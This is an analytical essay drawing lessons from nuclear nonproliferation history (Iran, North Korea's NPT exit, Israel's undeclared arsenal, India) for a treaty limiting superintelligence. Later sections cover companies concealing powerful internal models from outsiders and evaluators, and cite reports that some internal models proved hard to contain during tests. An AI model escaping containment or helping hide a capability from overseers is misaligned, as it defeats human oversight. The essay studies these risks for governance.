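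A norm against superintelligence bids could easily lead governments to treat lesser violations like real bids. The MIRI draft presumes that any unauthorised training run above its limits aims at superintelligence. If governments responded to every such run on that basis, a developer that had already passed 10^24 FLOP would have little reason to stop at 10^25.

Lighter penalties for early breaches would preserve that reason. Governments could first switch off the offending data centre, then cut off its owner's chip supply, and sanction the host country only if it protected the project. The offender would also need to know that stopping would end the punishment.

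Mild penalties take time to work, and governments that don't know where the point of no return lies will want to act early and severely. Israel gave a similar reason for attacking Iran before it had a weapon. This is a good argument for setting compute limits far below what anyone considers dangerous. MIRI's low limit would ban many harmless projects, but it would also allow time for several warnings before anyone had to consider force.

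### When one party leaves the bargain

The other parties all stayed in the 2015 deal after the United States withdrew, but in practice it lasted only about another year, because the United States controlled Iran's economic reward for complying. European governments wanted to keep trading with Iran, but their companies cared more about the American market.

An AI agreement could probably survive losing a party that supplies little and threatens nobody, but it could hardly survive losing the United States or China. Each would be restraining itself mainly because the other was, so if one left, the other would have to resume development or accept falling behind.

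The deal was also easy to leave. The Senate never ratified it, and a new president could end American participation with an announcement. A formal treaty would be somewhat harder to leave, though Trump also withdrew from the 1987 missile treaty with Moscow in 2019.

The United States could reimpose sanctions at once, while Iran took years to rebuild its stock of enriched uranium. Iran then gained experience in running advanced centrifuges, which no later agreement could take away. With AI, the equivalent would be better training methods, which researchers would still know after their government rejoined an agreement. A party that had destroyed its chips would be in the weaker position if the agreement ended, so each side would want to make concessions gradually and at the same pace.

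Snapback is a more encouraging precedent. Its designers expected a permanent member of the Security Council to protect Iran, so they made UN sanctions return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. An AI agreement could likewise make chip restrictions return automatically unless the parties voted to waive them. But Russia and China declined to recognise the restored sanctions, and a voting rule would have even less effect on a violator as powerful as the United States or China.

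### Sabotage as enforcement

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an AI counterpart to enforcing nonproliferation by force. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project rather than risk domination or a loss of control. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after nuclear deterrence's mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in this situation.

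The sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would first watch the project. Hackers might then quietly corrupt a training run, and later attack a data centre's power supply or cooling. Bombing the data centre would be a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps clear in advance, and to keep data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

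Iran has been through a similar sequence. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them within months. Assassinations and explosions followed over the next decade, but Iran was closer to a bomb at the end of the decade than at the start. The sabotage may have delayed the program, but governments eventually turned to air strikes.

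A superintelligence project might be easier to disrupt, because it needs huge amounts of electricity at a few large sites. But it might also recover faster, because developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from the last one. Bombing a data centre would destroy its chips, but copies stored elsewhere could survive, much as Iran's uranium may have survived the strikes.

The larger difference is that Israel and the United States could bomb Iran without fear of nuclear retaliation, whereas a strike on the United States or China, the most likely sources of a superintelligence bid, could start a nuclear war. Supporters would answer that covert sabotage carries less risk and that leaders would accept great danger to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Even so, the threat of punishment would be most credible against weaker states, which are the least likely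 to make a bid.

Sabotage could also undermine inspection. Under the MIRI draft, governments would declare where their chips are, which would also give their rivals a list of targets. Iran declared the Isfahan plant the day before the bombing began. Nothing suggests that the declaration caused the attack, but Iran has since kept the plant's location secret. A government that expected its rivals to bomb its data centres might do the same.

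## North Korea: leaving the treaty and keeping the bomb

Iran has stayed in the NPT and, as far as anyone knows, has no bomb. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, tested a bomb less than four years later and now has dozens of them. No other member has announced its withdrawal, so North Korea is the only precedent for what might happen if Iran withdrew, as bills in its parliament propose, or if a country left an AI agreement.

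### From joining to the first withdrawal notice

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985, apparently without enthusiasm. In *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, Fischer (1997) repeats widespread reports that the Soviet Union had made membership a condition for supplying power reactors. The Soviet Union never delivered the reactors.

New members have 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea took more than six years. Meanwhile it started up a small reactor of its own at Yongbyon and began building a reprocessing plant nearby, so for several years it could make plutonium without inspectors watching.

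Inspectors arrived in May 1992 and soon found signs of plutonium that North Korea hadn't declared. North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams, all in 1990, but chemical analysis pointed to several rounds of reprocessing. The inspectors asked to visit two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, which could have shown how much reprocessing had taken place. North Korea refused, and in February 1993 it also refused a formal special inspection, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

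On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. The United States offered talks, and North Korea suspended its notice on the 89th day, just before it would have taken effect.

### The Agreed Framework and its collapse

In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct how the reactor had been used. The fuel held enough plutonium for about five bombs. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June to calm the crisis, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework.

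North Korea promised to freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant, stop building two larger reactors and eventually dismantle all of them. The United States promised to arrange for two modern power reactors to be built and to supply fuel oil in the meantime. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze.

The freeze held for eight years, and North Korea never finished the larger reactors, which could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. But the fuel unloaded in 1994 stayed in the country. The promised reactors were also years behind schedule. The first was supposed to be complete in 2003, but workers didn't pour the first concrete until August 2002.

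In October 2002 American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment program. North Korea later denied admitting it. The United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments, and in December North Korea cut the inspectors' seals, disabled their cameras and ordered them to leave. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the treaty and said it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons" (PBS 2003).

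Later that year North Korea reprocessed the old fuel. It declared in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons, agreed that September to give them up, and tested one on 9 October 2006. It readmitted inspectors in 2007 but expelled them in 2009, and none has returned. It has carried out six tests, the last in 2017.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that North Korea has assembled about 60 warheads and has enough material for at least 30 more (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). The estimate has risen by 10 warheads in a year and by 30 since 2023 (The Asia Business Daily, *President Lee*, 2026).

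These numbers are uncertain. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026) puts the plutonium stock at only about 40 kilograms, enough for five bombs by the IAEA's measure. Most of the estimated arsenal must therefore depend on uranium enriched in plants that inspectors can't enter. In November 2026 the IAEA's director general reported another extension to the original Yongbyon enrichment plant. The agency relies on satellite images and public information, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

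### Whether the withdrawal was valid

Article X requires a member leaving the treaty to give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice, and to say which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

In 2003, North Korea gave one day's notice that it was leaving the treaty. It reasoned that 89 days of the notice period had already passed in 1993, so only one remained (Bunn and Timerbaev 2005). Most observers instead counted three months from the new announcement, which made the exit effective on 10 April 2003. VOA reported that the Japanese government thought North Korea was still bound after that date because it hadn't followed the procedure.

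In *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, Kirgis (2003) thinks the withdrawal may have been valid even though North Korea skipped the required notice. The treaty words the notice requirement as a promise, so a state that breaks it might owe compensation to anyone harmed but still have left the treaty. Each member also decides for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger. International law may require it to decide in good faith, but the NPT doesn't appoint anyone to check whether it did.

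No official body settled whether North Korea had left the treaty. When NPT members met in Geneva that spring, the chairman took custody of North Korea's nameplate so that the meeting would not have to decide whether the country was still a member (Arms Control Association's *NPT Meeting Confronts New Nuclear Threats*). After the 2006 test, the Security Council demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal announcement and also that it return to the treaty, which leaves the matter about as unclear as before. North Korea's UN envoy repeated in May 2026 that the treaty does not bind it, according to CP24's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non proliferation treaty* (2026).

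The history of the NPT's withdrawal clause helps explain why it requires notice. Bunn and Rhinelander (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, trace the clause to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, which let members leave without telling the Security Council. The NPT's drafters added a requirement to notify the Council. When Brazil objected that this made leaving harder, the Soviet delegate replied that the treaty's effectiveness was bound to depend on the Council's powers. Bunn had helped negotiate the NPT, and he and Rhinelander conclude that the Council can delay or block a withdrawal that threatens peace.

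There is a good case that the UN Security Council had the power to act when North Korea announced it was leaving the treaty. But the Council needs the consent of all five permanent members, and it did nothing in the three months after the announcement.

### Why nobody stopped it

North Korea could do terrible damage even before it had nuclear weapons. Seoul is about 50 kilometres from the border, and North Korea has thousands of artillery pieces and rockets that threaten the city and its surroundings. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, the US defence secretary concluded during the first crisis that force was necessary to keep North Korea from getting the bomb. The United States negotiated instead. Israel did not risk comparable retaliation when it bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria.

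China wanted to keep the North Korean government in power, since its collapse could send refugees across the border and bring American troops closer. In 1993 China would not promise to let a Security Council resolution through. On 8 April 2003 it blocked even a statement criticising North Korea, as du Preez and Potter (2003) recount in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*. The next day the Council expressed "concern". The United States, then fighting in Iraq, had put the issue on the agenda but didn't press for action. North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war.

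Once North Korea had weapons, other governments had much less to bargain with. An attack became more dangerous, and any deal had to offer something worth more to Kim's government than the weapons. A ruling party commentary in March 2003 had already included a reference to avoiding "the miserable fate of Iraq", as the Acronym Institute noted. The overthrow of Muammar Gaddafi in Libya, eight years after he gave up his weapons program, must have made disarming look even more dangerous.

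Enforcement might have been easier in the late 1980s, when North Korea was overdue on its safeguards agreement and still wanted Soviet reactors. The Soviet Union had used the offer of reactors to get North Korea into the treaty, but nobody managed to use it to get inspectors in on time.

### What sanctions achieved

The Security Council first imposed sanctions after the 2006 test, covering weapons, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods. In 2016 and 2017 it went much further, banning North Korean exports of coal, textiles and seafood and capping imports of refined oil. The country's recorded exports fell by more than 80 percent in 2018. At the Hanoi summit in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to close facilities at Yongbyon if the United States lifted the main sanctions, but Trump refused.

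The sanctions hurt North Korea enough that Washington could offer relief from them in negotiations. They may also have slowed the weapons program, though nobody knows how large the arsenal would be without them. The arsenal still grew, partly because North Korea found other income. UN experts were investigating cyberattacks that may have brought in about $3 billion between 2017 and 2023.

Those experts stopped reporting to the Council after Russia vetoed the renewal of their panel in March 2024. The panel had documented sanctions violations for almost 15 years. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted to keep it and China abstained. Russia was buying North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine, in breach of sanctions it had voted for. The sanctions remain legally in force. The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up a replacement team that October,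 but it has no UN mandate and neither Russia nor China takes part.

### Signs of acceptance in 2025 and 2026

No major power has formally recognised North Korea as a nuclear-weapon state, and the NPT has no procedure for adding one. But some leaders now speak less carefully about its status. Russia's foreign minister called denuclearisation a "closed issue" in 2024, and Trump has casually called North Korea a nuclear power several times since January 2025.

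China has mostly stopped mentioning North Korea's denuclearisation. Kim made a state visit to Beijing on 1 and 2 December 2026, and neither government publicly referred to denuclearisation afterwards. *China does not recognize North Korea as nuclear power* (Yi, 2026) reports a briefing by a senior official in South Korea's presidential office, who noted that Chinese statements had also omitted it after two earlier meetings. The official did not think Beijing had accepted North Korea as a nuclear power, because China, the United States and Russia had jointly affirmed their commitment to nonproliferation in November. Washington had also told Seoul it would not recognise North Korea as a nuclear power. South Korea has an interest in making these claims, and the official admitted that China's silence could send North Korea the wrong message.

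North Korea declared in June that denuclearisation was "terminated irreversibly", as translated in *North Korea says 'denuclearisation' is a matter terminated irreversibly* (AsiaOne, 2026). Kim has said he could return to talks if Washington respects his country's nuclear status. Some analysts would accept at least part of that condition. Bernal (2026), in *Why the US must get real about North Korea's nuclear status*, calls American hopes of denuclearisation wishful thinking and warns that each year without negotiations lets North Korea improve its arsenal.

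Talks that accepted North Korea's arsenal for now might limit it, but other governments would see that a state can leave the treaty, build a bomb, wait 20 years and get most of what it wanted. Negotiators could perhaps agree to a freeze while keeping disarmament as the stated goal, but other governments would probably judge the arrangement by whether sanctions were lifted.

### Whether a member has ever built a bomb inside the treaty

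Defenders of the NPT sometimes say that no state has built a nuclear weapon while a member. On the usual account this is true, because North Korea's first test came more than three years after it left. Membership also forced North Korea to refuse inspectors in public, since it could not give them what they asked for and keep its secrets. Other governments therefore had a decade of warning before the withdrawal took effect.

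But North Korea did much of the work while it was a member of the treaty. It started its reactor and built its reprocessing plant in that period, and du Preez and Potter say many people believed it also separated enough plutonium for one or two weapons. American intelligence agencies judged in the mid-1990s that it had probably already made one or two bombs. If they were right, the claim is false, but no public evidence settles whether they were.

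The claim that no member has built a bomb also depends on North Korea's withdrawal being valid. If a government holds, as Japan did in 2003, that North Korea never properly left the treaty, it can't also make that claim.

It is easier to defend the narrower claim that no state is known to have built a bomb while giving inspectors all the access they requested. That is still a considerable achievement, but inspection deserves as much credit for it as treaty membership.

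### How other treaties handle exit

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, surveyed the exit terms of treaties in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). He found that none of them set conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly cover what happens when one member wants to leave early.

| Agreement | Notice required | Members that have used the clause |
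|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years, after a minimum term | Japan |
| NPT (1968) | 3 months | North Korea |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | United States |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months, longer if the state is at war | None |

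For AI, Finke imagines an agreement between China and the NATO countries to cap training compute. It would end after five years unless its members had agreed on conditions for relaxing the cap or voted for a two-year extension. Any member could leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events had occurred.

The four-month figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. Members would want to be free of the cap before that country could overtake them. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre will take 12 months to build, but one company finished a frontier facility in about four. Finke therefore recommends four months, and warns that this figure would change if construction got faster or members could reliably control other countries' chips.

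### Notice periods and the speed of AI

Finke's reasoning implies a maximum notice period, because with a longer one, members might still be bound when the outsider's data centre opened. The NPT's three months were meant to give everyone else time to respond to the state that was leaving. That purpose favours a longer period, so no single length suits both.

A country leaving an AI agreement would probably already have its data centres. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100 chips could perform 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft, in about 116 days. A country that ignored the limit from the day it gave notice could finish the run before its notice expired, so the notice period wouldn't protect anyone. Nobody knows whether a run of that size would produce superintelligence.

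North Korea expelled inspectors two weeks before it announced its withdrawal, and restarted its reactor during the three months that followed. An AI agreement would need to keep both the limits and the inspectors in place until a withdrawing member's notice period ends. It would also need to treat the removal of inspectors as a breach that frees the other members to respond immediately.

If the leaver did comply until the end, an open exit would be much safer than a secret program. In Gan's model, the time available to respond to cheating starts running before anyone has discovered it, whereas with an announced exit everyone knows when that time starts. This is a good reason to have an exit clause, because a government that wants to leave and has no lawful way out may cheat instead.

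A notice period is useful only if the other members can act during it. If they mainly fear that the departing country will dominate them, they can prepare to resume their own development. If they fear that superintelligence would kill everyone, racing to build it first would not protect them, and they have to either persuade the country to stay or stop it by force. On that view, no notice period makes withdrawal acceptable. The MIRI draft comes close to this position, since its rule about stopping countries outside the agreement would presumably cover former members.

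### Whether states would join without an exit

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could develop frontier AI, partly because of the disputes over North Korea's exit and partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is an odd precedent for omitting the clause, because it let members leave from the end of 1936 if they gave two years' notice. The lock-in delayed Japan's exit, but the notice period gave it time to prepare. Japan was already designing the *Yamato*, a battleship far above the treaty's size limit, when it gave notice in December 1934, and it began building the ship in 1937.

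Omitting the clause would not entirely rule out withdrawal either. The general law of treaties sometimes lets a state leave an agreement that has no exit clause, for instance if circumstances change so fundamentally that its obligations become quite different. Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as such a change. The UN Charter has no exit clause, but Indonesia withdrew in 1965, though it returned the following year.

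The United States and China would probably refuse to join an AI agreement they could never leave. Neither knows how fast AI will advance or what the other will do, and the US Senate would have to agree to bind every future president. They may join only if the agreement has an exit clause, in which case it is better to slow and penalize withdrawal than to forbid it.

Bunn and Rhinelander describe two proposals that governments made after North Korea left the NPT. Germany proposed that a state accused of violations should not be able to withdraw, and France proposed that a state that leaves should give up the nuclear technology it acquired as a member. NPT members adopted neither. The French rule would have done little about Yongbyon, because North Korea had built that reactor itself and nobody could go in and collect the plutonium.

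The French idea might work better for AI. If chips had the kind of lock that Plan A proposes, a country that left the agreement could lose the use of its chips without anyone crossing its border. The lock would have to withstand a government's best engineers, though, and it would not affect chips the country had made for itself. It would also have to be in place in the United States and China before either wanted to leave.

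## Israel's undeclared arsenal and undeclared AI programs

Israel never joined the NPT, so unlike North Korea, it had no treaty to leave. It has probably had nuclear weapons since 1967 but has never officially confirmed or denied having them, a policy scholars call "opacity." The UN has never imposed sanctions on Israel over its arsenal. An AI developer could try a similar policy with a powerful model that it uses but never releases.

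### The textile factory at Dimona

In early 1960, American diplomats flying over the Negev desert in an Israeli helicopter asked about a construction site below. Their escort told them it was a textile factory, as CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026) recounts. The site was the Dimona nuclear complex, and US intelligence worked this out within months.

American experts then began visiting Dimona, but they never found the underground plant that made plutonium for bombs. According to a 2024 Israeli documentary cited by CNN, officials walled off the elevator to it before the visitors arrived. The visitors knew they were missing things, and after the July 1969 visit some of the team complained that their own government would not support a real inspection in which they could ask "directly pertinent questions". The National Security Archive (2006), a research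 group that publishes declassified documents, includes their report in its collection on the Israeli program.

Israel had a device by 1967, according to the same collection. The NPT counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a device before 1 January 1967. Israel hadn't, so it could have joined only by giving up its weapons. Because it stayed out, it never made the Article II promise and never had to declare its reactor at Dimona, which SIPRI notes is still outside international safeguards.

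### Two meanings of "introduce"

Since the 1960s Israel has officially promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969* (Burr and Cohen 2014) describes what happened when an American official tried to find out what the promise meant.

In November 1968, Paul Warnke of the Pentagon was negotiating the sale of Phantom jets to Israel with its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin. Warnke argued that a country introduced nuclear weapons once it had all the physical parts of one. Rabin said that, in his personal view, introducing them required a test or an official public acknowledgement. By that definition, Israel could own any number of bombs without breaking its pledge not to introduce them. President Johnson told Warnke to drop the matter, and in the letters that completed the sale each government kept its own interpretation.

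### The Nixon-Meir understanding

Richard Nixon became president two months later. The Pentagon wanted to threaten to withhold the jets unless Israel stopped its weapons work. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, warned that failing to apply pressure "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, at first seemed to agree, but he was also coming to think that it might be enough for Israel to keep its weapons secret. He wrote on a draft memo that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Nixon refused to use the jets as leverage, which left his officials with no means of pressuring Israel.

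On 26 September 1969 Nixon met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, alone. Nobody has found a record of their agreement in either country's archives. The historian Avner Cohen has reconstructed it from what officials wrote afterwards, most fully with William Burr in *Israel crosses the threshold* (2006). Apparently, Meir promised that Israel would not test a weapon, declare one or let its program become visible, and Nixon promised in return to stop pressing Israel about the program.

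Later records fit this account well. In February 1970, Rabin told Kissinger that, in light of the conversation, Israel had no intention of signing the NPT. The White House ended the Dimona visits without telling lower-level officials, one of whom was still trying to arrange the next visit in June. When a congressman asked about the Israeli program in 1975, the State Department refused to say it was certain that Israel had the bomb, although US intelligence was convinced.

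Later presidents seem to have kept the arrangement. Every president since Bill Clinton has reportedly signed a letter indicating that arms control efforts would not target Israel, according to Beyond Nuclear International's *A new report from ICAN looks at the reality and implications* (2024), which summarises work by an antinuclear campaign group.

### The Vela flash and Vanunu's photographs

Israel may have broken Meir's promise by testing a nuclear weapon. On 22 September 1979, the American satellite Vela 6911 detected a double flash between Africa and Antarctica, of the kind a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces. Dilawar recounts in *The only mystery about Israel's nukes is when they might be used* that US intelligence suspected an Israeli test with South African help, but that a panel appointed by President Carter rejected this explanation.

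Carter had good reason to welcome the doubt. He had brokered peace between Israel and Egypt six months earlier, and a 1977 American law required him to cut off most aid to a country that newly tested a nuclear device. Many specialists still think the flash was a test, but without official confirmation it had almost no effect.

In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave the *Sunday Times* photographs of the underground plant there. Experts who studied them concluded that Israel had made enough plutonium for 100 to 200 weapons, several times what most people had assumed. Israeli agents lured Vanunu to Rome and kidnapped him, and an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Even then, Israel didn't confirm that it had the bomb, and the US government didn't ask it to.

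The current estimate is lower, at 90 warheads. Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists gave that figure in November 2026, unchanged from 2021, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction*. The Times of Israel's *Israel has some 90 nuclear bombs* (2026) reports that Israel could produce up to 250 more, but the experts think it makes new warheads only to replace old ones. Satellite images show substantial construction at Dimona, but outsiders can't say for sure what it is for.

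Israeli leaders have occasionally slipped. In 2006 Prime Minister Ehud Olmert in effect confirmed the arsenal, as a post in Arms Control Wonk's *Israel’s bomb* collection describes. The policy of opacity survived that too. Almost everyone has known about the arsenal for decades, so the policy evidently depends on other governments choosing not to act on what they know.

### Whether opacity helped the nonproliferation norm

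If Israel had declared itself the sixth nuclear power in 1969, it could have persuaded other countries to delay ratifying the NPT. The treaty did not enter into force until March 1970, and West Germany and Japan had not yet ratified it. Egypt ratified in 1981, well after Israel had the bomb, and its leaders might have found that much harder if Israel had openly declared its arsenal.

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig makes a similar argument about today. He told CNN that an Israeli announcement "may increase pressures on other countries in the region to follow suit". It might also oblige the United States to consider sanctions on one of its closest partners.

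Israel's opacity didn't reassure everyone. Iraq, Libya and Syria all worked secretly towards a bomb while Israel said nothing about its own. They had other motives as well, but their leaders had little doubt that Israel was developing nuclear weapons at Dimona.

Washington won't discuss Israel's nuclear arsenal, and Egypt argues that this silence has made the norm look selective. When NPT members made the treaty permanent in 1995, Arab governments got a resolution in return that called for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. A conference on the idea, planned for 2012, never met, and disagreement over it caused the NPT's 2015 review conference to fail. Egypt still refuses the Additional Protocol, which would let inspectors see more of its nuclear work, as long as Israel stays outside the treaty.

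In May 2026, 30 Democrats in Congress, led by Joaquin Castro, asked how the United States could have a consistent policy on nuclear weapons in the region while staying silent about Israel's. Castro calls the silence "reckless and dangerous", partly because the United States has been fighting beside Israel without knowing when Israel would use a nuclear weapon. On whether Israel has nuclear weapons, Secretary of State Marco Rubio went further than most of his predecessors at a hearing in June, saying "most of the world assesses that they do".

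Israel's secrecy about its nuclear arsenal probably helped the norm around 1970, when the NPT was fragile. It is harder to defend after two wars in which Israel, which is outside the treaty and has about 90 warheads, bombed Iran, a member that had none. Announcing the arsenal could still make things worse, especially in Saudi Arabia, which has promised to match Iran's nuclear program. But governments in the region already plan around the arsenal, so it is unclear how much an announcement would tell them.

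### India's open route to acceptance

India also stayed outside the NPT, but it tested openly, exploding a device in 1974 that it called peaceful. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and listing items they would export only under safeguards, as Asterisk describes.

India did not test again for 24 years. In May 1998 it exploded five more devices and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistan tested its own weapons within three weeks. This is the best evidence for Kroenig's worry about announcements, although Pakistan already had the means to make nuclear weapons. The UN Security Council condemned both countries and called on them to stop. The United States cut off aid to them and opposed international loans to them.

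The United States had lifted most of its sanctions by the end of 2001. It increasingly wanted India as a partner against China, and in 2005 President George W. Bush offered India civilian nuclear trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group granted the necessary waiver in September 2008. India kept its bombs but agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, put the civilian ones under safeguards and continue its pause in testing. Pakistan wanted the same treatment but didn't get it.

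India went from international condemnation to a special exemption in ten years, and it has kept building up its forces. SIPRI now lists 12 Indian warheads as deployed on missiles in peacetime, according to The Wire's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads mounted on missiles during peacetime* (2026). Israel never faced sanctions like India's, but the main suppliers still won't sell it a power reactor. Breaking the norm openly brought heavier penalties at first, but a country that great powers wanted as a friend could withstand them.

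### What opacity needed

Three circumstances made the Israeli policy possible:

- **A weapon that works without use.** A bomb deters enemies from inside a bunker, so Israel never had to show it.
- **A patron willing not to ask.** The United States knew, and decided that a public answer would be worse than none.
- **No legal duty to declare.** As a non-member, Israel broke no treaty promise by keeping quiet.

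A superintelligence bid would meet each of these only partly.

### Profiting from a model that nobody outside has seen

A superintelligence would be worth very little unless it was used, and some uses would be hard to miss. If a company suddenly announced cures for a dozen diseases, or a rival's military networks all failed in one night, people would wonder how it had happened.

But a developer could also use such a model secretly, to do AI research or to write training material for a weaker model that it sells. Outsiders would see only that the developer's products were getting better, which they expect of every AI company.

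Something like this may already be happening on a smaller scale. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who think AI's power is growing faster than people's ability to control it. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the sources described internal models far more capable than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has released. They said some were difficult or even impossible to contain during tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, offer outsiders narrower products, or stop training stronger ones.

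Nobody in these reports says that either company has superintelligence, and the staff who want to keep models internal are worried about safety. But from outside, a company that holds back a dangerous model out of caution looks the same as one hiding a bid, and a norm that discouraged only public release would reward both.

Opacity suits AI badly in one respect. Israel benefits when its enemies suspect that it has the bomb, because they have to reckon with retaliation. But a government that suspected a rival was close to superintelligence might decide that it had to get there first or sabotage the rival's project. An AI developer would therefore need to keep others from even suspecting its progress, at least until its system could protect it, and Israel lost that kind of secrecy early on.

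### Governments that would rather not know

For an American or Chinese developer, the patron would be its own government. If the two countries had agreed to a ban, a government that discovered a breach by one of its companies would have to choose between reporting it to the other side and keeping the advantage. Kissinger's reasoning would be tempting, because the agreement would survive and the country would stay ahead as long as nobody outside knew.

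The US government could be relaxed about Dimona partly because Israel was never likely to aim a bomb at the United States. A superintelligence, however, could endanger the government that tolerated it, either through an accident or because the company used it to become more powerful than the state. This gives a government a strong reason to question its own developers, but a weaker one to share the answers with a rival. The most likely outcome is something like 1975, when US intelligence agencies knew about Israel's bomb but Congress got an evasive reply.

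The United States would probably tolerate an undeclared AI program in a smaller allied country less than it tolerated Israel's nuclear arsenal. It could accept an ally with a few bombs because it had thousands, but it could not count on staying dominant over an ally that had the only superintelligence.

### What the law requires about internal models

The legal position has changed quickly. Developers now have some duties to tell governments about models they use only internally, though not many:

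| Law | Duties that reach internal models | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use, and summarise any assessments of those risks, normally every three months | The public sees the general approach; the state's emergency office gets the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly similar to California's, with serious incidents reported within 72 hours | The public and a state office |
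| The EU's AI Act, enforceable against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | Notify the Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but it is disputed whether this covers a model never offered in Europe | The European Commission |

California's law applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. These companies must publish a report on a new model when they "deploy" it, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A company can therefore run a model internally indefinitely without publishing that report.

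California's definition of "deploy" is very close to Rabin's definition of "introduce". Under it, a company could promise never to be the first to deploy superintelligence and keep that promise while running one in its own data centre. The MIRI draft avoids this problem because it bans development as well as deployment.

The quarterly summaries are more useful, because they should alert officials to a dangerous internal model. But California exempts them from its public records law, and the state does not have to tell other countries. The summaries also cover only the assessments a company has made.

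The EU's AI Act mostly applies when a developer puts a model on the European market. Its preamble suggests an exception for models used in purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A hidden model that trained a public one might count as essential to that product, though the company's lawyers would surely argue that it didn't.

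All three laws improve on Israel's situation, in which no inspector had a right to an answer about Dimona. But they are about managing risk, so a company that filed every summary on time could build superintelligence without breaking any of them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could learn about an undeclared model before any regulator does. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised them continuing access to training as well as to finished models. In October the company announced that it had given a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

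According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), a six-person METR team works in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment and can use its internal tools. The team is far better placed to detect a hidden program than the Americans who toured Dimona about once a year. Because the team shares tools with Anthropic's own researchers, the company would have difficulty hiding a model that those researchers use every day.

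*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

This criticism is right that METR couldn't make Anthropic stop anything. But uncovering a secret program takes less authority than stopping one. The evaluators would only have to see the program and be free to report it, and their freedom to report is the weaker of the two. Anthropic may redact non-public information from METR's reports, and it says its redactions so far have protected details that could help other developers. The existence of a much stronger model could easily count as such a detail.

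METR has the right to disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers would then know that something important was missing, but not what it was. Under a ban, evaluators would also need a duty to report a suspected bid to an outside authority, and the company would have to be barred from editing that report or ending their access. Otherwise their visits could end as quietly as the visits to Dimona did.

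### How long an undeclared program could last

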